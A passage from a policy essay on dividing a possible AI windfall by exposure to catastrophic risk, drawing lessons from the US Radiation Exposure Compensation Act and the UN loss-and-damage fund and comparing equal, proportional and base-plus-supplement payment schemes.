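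A strong aversion to extinction also brings proportional shares closer together. If we count each death in an extinction as twice as bad as any other death, the payments on Greenblatt's figures change from $12,600 and $7,400 to about $11,700 and $8,300, because everyone shares the risk of extinction, which now counts for more.

Keeney wrote his companion paper, *Utility Functions for Equity and Public Risk* (1980), with power plants in mind, where a small group often bears the risk and other people get the electricity. With AI this may be reversed, since everyone bears some of the risk and a small group could get most of the profit. Paying everyone something corrects much of that unfairness, even before anyone measures who is more exposed.

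### Fallout and county lines

Since 1990, when Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA), the United States has been paying people for a danger that its government created. The act covers people who lived downwind of nuclear tests, took part in the tests, or worked with uranium, and since 2025 also people who lived near certain nuclear waste. The Office of Rep. Moylan's *RECA FAQs* explains that applicants must show that they were in a listed place or job and later developed a listed disease. The act pays for illness and not for risk alone, so someone who breathed fallout for ten years and stayed healthy gets nothing.

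RECA uses location as a proxy for radiation dose, which was not measured for most people at the time. Applicants therefore don't have to prove that fallout caused their cancer, which would usually be impossible. Uranium miners can qualify with either a recorded radiation dose or at least a year of work, so a miner whose employer kept no dose records can still apply.

But fallout crosses county lines. PSR Arizona's *RECA Passes in Trump's Big Bill* (2025) lists the areas that now count as downwind, which in Nevada include four counties and part of Clark County, but not Las Vegas. In Arizona, RECA left out residents of Mohave County south of the Grand Canyon until 2025. "For years we, as downwinders, have lived with the lethal consequences," one of them said in *Congress restores 'Downwinder' funds, expands eligibility*.

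The act also excluded downwinders in New Mexico, even though the first nuclear explosion took place there in 1945. They could not claim until Congress expanded the act in July 2025, 35 years after it passed. Roll Call's *Reconciliation law offers radiation compensation to more people* (2025) reports that people with a listed disease now qualify if they lived in New Mexico for at least a year between 1944 and 1962. Congress also raised payments to $100,000, from $50,000 for downwinders and $75,000 for test participants.

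The program had expired in June 2024, according to Tuba City Regional Health Care's *Radiation Exposure Screening and Education Program (RESEP)*, and nobody could apply again until the expansion. The program will accept new claims only until the end of 2027. The act lets spouses, children and other close relatives claim for someone who has died, so a late correction still helps a family, though it does less for the person who had cancer in 1995.

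Moylan, who represents Guam in Congress, wants to add Guam, Colorado, Montana, the rest of Nevada and Arizona, and 113 more ZIP codes near nuclear waste. His bill would also let excluded groups petition the government to add them, which would help groups whose member of Congress isn't pushing for their inclusion.

Proxies can also lead to payments for illnesses that the exposure probably didn't cause. A lifelong smoker with lung cancer can collect $100,000 if he lived in the right county. That seems acceptable for the sake of a simple rule. The exclusions do more harm, largely because the payment is all or nothing. If two neighbors with the same cancer live on either side of a county line, one could get $100,000 and the other nothing.

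### A fund for vulnerable countries

The United Nations' Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage chooses recipients by vulnerability. Its purpose is to help developing countries that are "particularly vulnerable" to climate change, according to UNFCCC's *Fund for responding to Loss and Damage*. In its first phase (2025 and 2026), it has $250 million for grants of $5 million to $20 million. At least half of that money is reserved for small island states and the least developed countries, according to a UNFCCC slide presentation, so the fund already gives some priority to groups at clearly higher risk.

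These two categories are easy to apply because the United Nations keeps lists of both, but they leave some people out. Pakistan is on neither list, although floods there killed more than 1,700 people in 2022. Its government can still apply for the other half of the money. Poor people in rich countries can't benefit, and people in poor countries depend on their governments to pass the help on. e-mc2.gr's *Loss and damage fund to hand out $250 million in initial phase* reports that the fund chose to begin with national responses to disasters rather than the community action that activists had wanted.

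So far the shortage of money has been a bigger problem than the choice of recipients. *Loss and Damage Fund Board Meeting Reveals Friction over World Bank Role* (Hong 2026), an article for the advocacy group Third World Network, reports that by the end of June the fund had received 176 requests worth $2.8 billion, about 11 times what it had. The staff had finished processing four of them, from Jamaica, Côte d'Ivoire, Nigeria and Haiti. The board met in July, considered none of the four, and postponed its next meeting from October to mid-December.

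It also set aside $92 million for a first package of projects. The board member from Antigua and Barbuda objected that approving them could use up money for countries whose requests the board had not yet seen. The member from Belize said the answer to so many requests could not be to make countries compete "for a place in the queue". They were both right, but any fund that can pay for only a tenth of its requests has to choose among them, whether by need, quality or date.

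The money depends on what governments are willing to give. Hong reports that developed countries on the board rejected a proposal for a pledging event in 2026. Schalatek (2026), in *Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage*, warned that the fund could remain a "largely empty shell". Hong's *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance* (2026) reports that the annual UN climate conference ended in November with rich and poor countries still divided over how much money there should be and how reliably it should arrive.

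An AI windfall might be large enough to avoid this kind of rationing, but only if its owners had committed to sharing it before they received it. A formula for measuring vulnerability, however good, is of little use if nobody has to pay into the fund.

### An equal base and a supplement

If shares were proportional to exposure and averaged $10,000, someone at risk only from extinction would still be due about $4,900 on Greenblatt's figures and about $8,800 on Levin's. Even a strictly proportional scheme would therefore pay everyone a substantial base, and the dispute is about how to divide the rest.

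A compromise would pay everyone the same base and add a supplement for people at clearly higher risk. Suppose the base is $9,000 and the more exposed half of humanity gets a $2,000 supplement. The table compares this with three other schemes, assuming that officials sort everyone correctly. The last two columns show how far each payment would be from one proportional to exposure.

| Scheme | More exposed half | Safer half | Error if Greenblatt is right | Error if Levin is right |
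|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $10,000 | $10,000 | $2,600 | $600 |
| Proportional, on Greenblatt's figures | $12,600 | $7,400 | None | $2,000 |
| Proportional, on Levin's figures | $10,600 | $9,400 | $2,000 | None |
| Base of $9,000 and supplement of $2,000 | $11,000 | $9,000 | $1,600 | $400 |

The base with a supplement comes closer to the correct shares than equal shares do, whichever figures are right. It is never exact, but both of its errors are smaller than the $2,000 error that a proportional scheme could produce if it used the wrong figures.

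It also makes sorting mistakes less costly. Someone whom officials wrongly put in the safer half would lose $2,000 of $11,000, or 18 percent. Under proportional shares based on Greenblatt's figures, they would lose $5,100 of $12,600, or 41 percent. Under RECA, they would lose the whole payment.

In practice officials couldn't identify half of humanity as clearly more exposed, so the supplement would have to go to a smaller group. If one person in ten received an extra $5,000, the base would be $9,500 and that person would get $14,500. On Greenblatt's figures, this could be about right for people roughly twice as likely as others to die in a partial catastrophe. On Levin's figures, it would be far too much. Even people certain to die in all his intermediate outcomes would have a total risk of 37 percent, compared with an average of 33 percent, so their proportional share would be about $11,200.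 The largest supplement that would be safe on both sets of figures is therefore around $1,000.

Deciding who should get it is harder. Nurses and other workers who can't avoid infected people have a good claim, because their jobs are easy to verify and there is fairly strong evidence from past epidemics that they are more exposed. So do people in poor countries that import much of their food, though after the largest nuclear wars many rich countries would run out of food as well. People who live near likely nuclear targets also have a claim, and consistency would require paying them in Washington as well as in Delhi. A government that found this unacceptable would really be trying to help the poor, which it could do more directly by paying according to income.

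The two existing schemes suggest some rules for a supplement. Officials should use facts that people can prove easily, such as a job or an address on a fixed past date, and excluded groups should be able to petition for inclusion without waiting for a new law. Heirs should be able to collect for someone who dies before officials correct a mistake. Officials should pay the base first, so that disputes about the supplement don't delay it.
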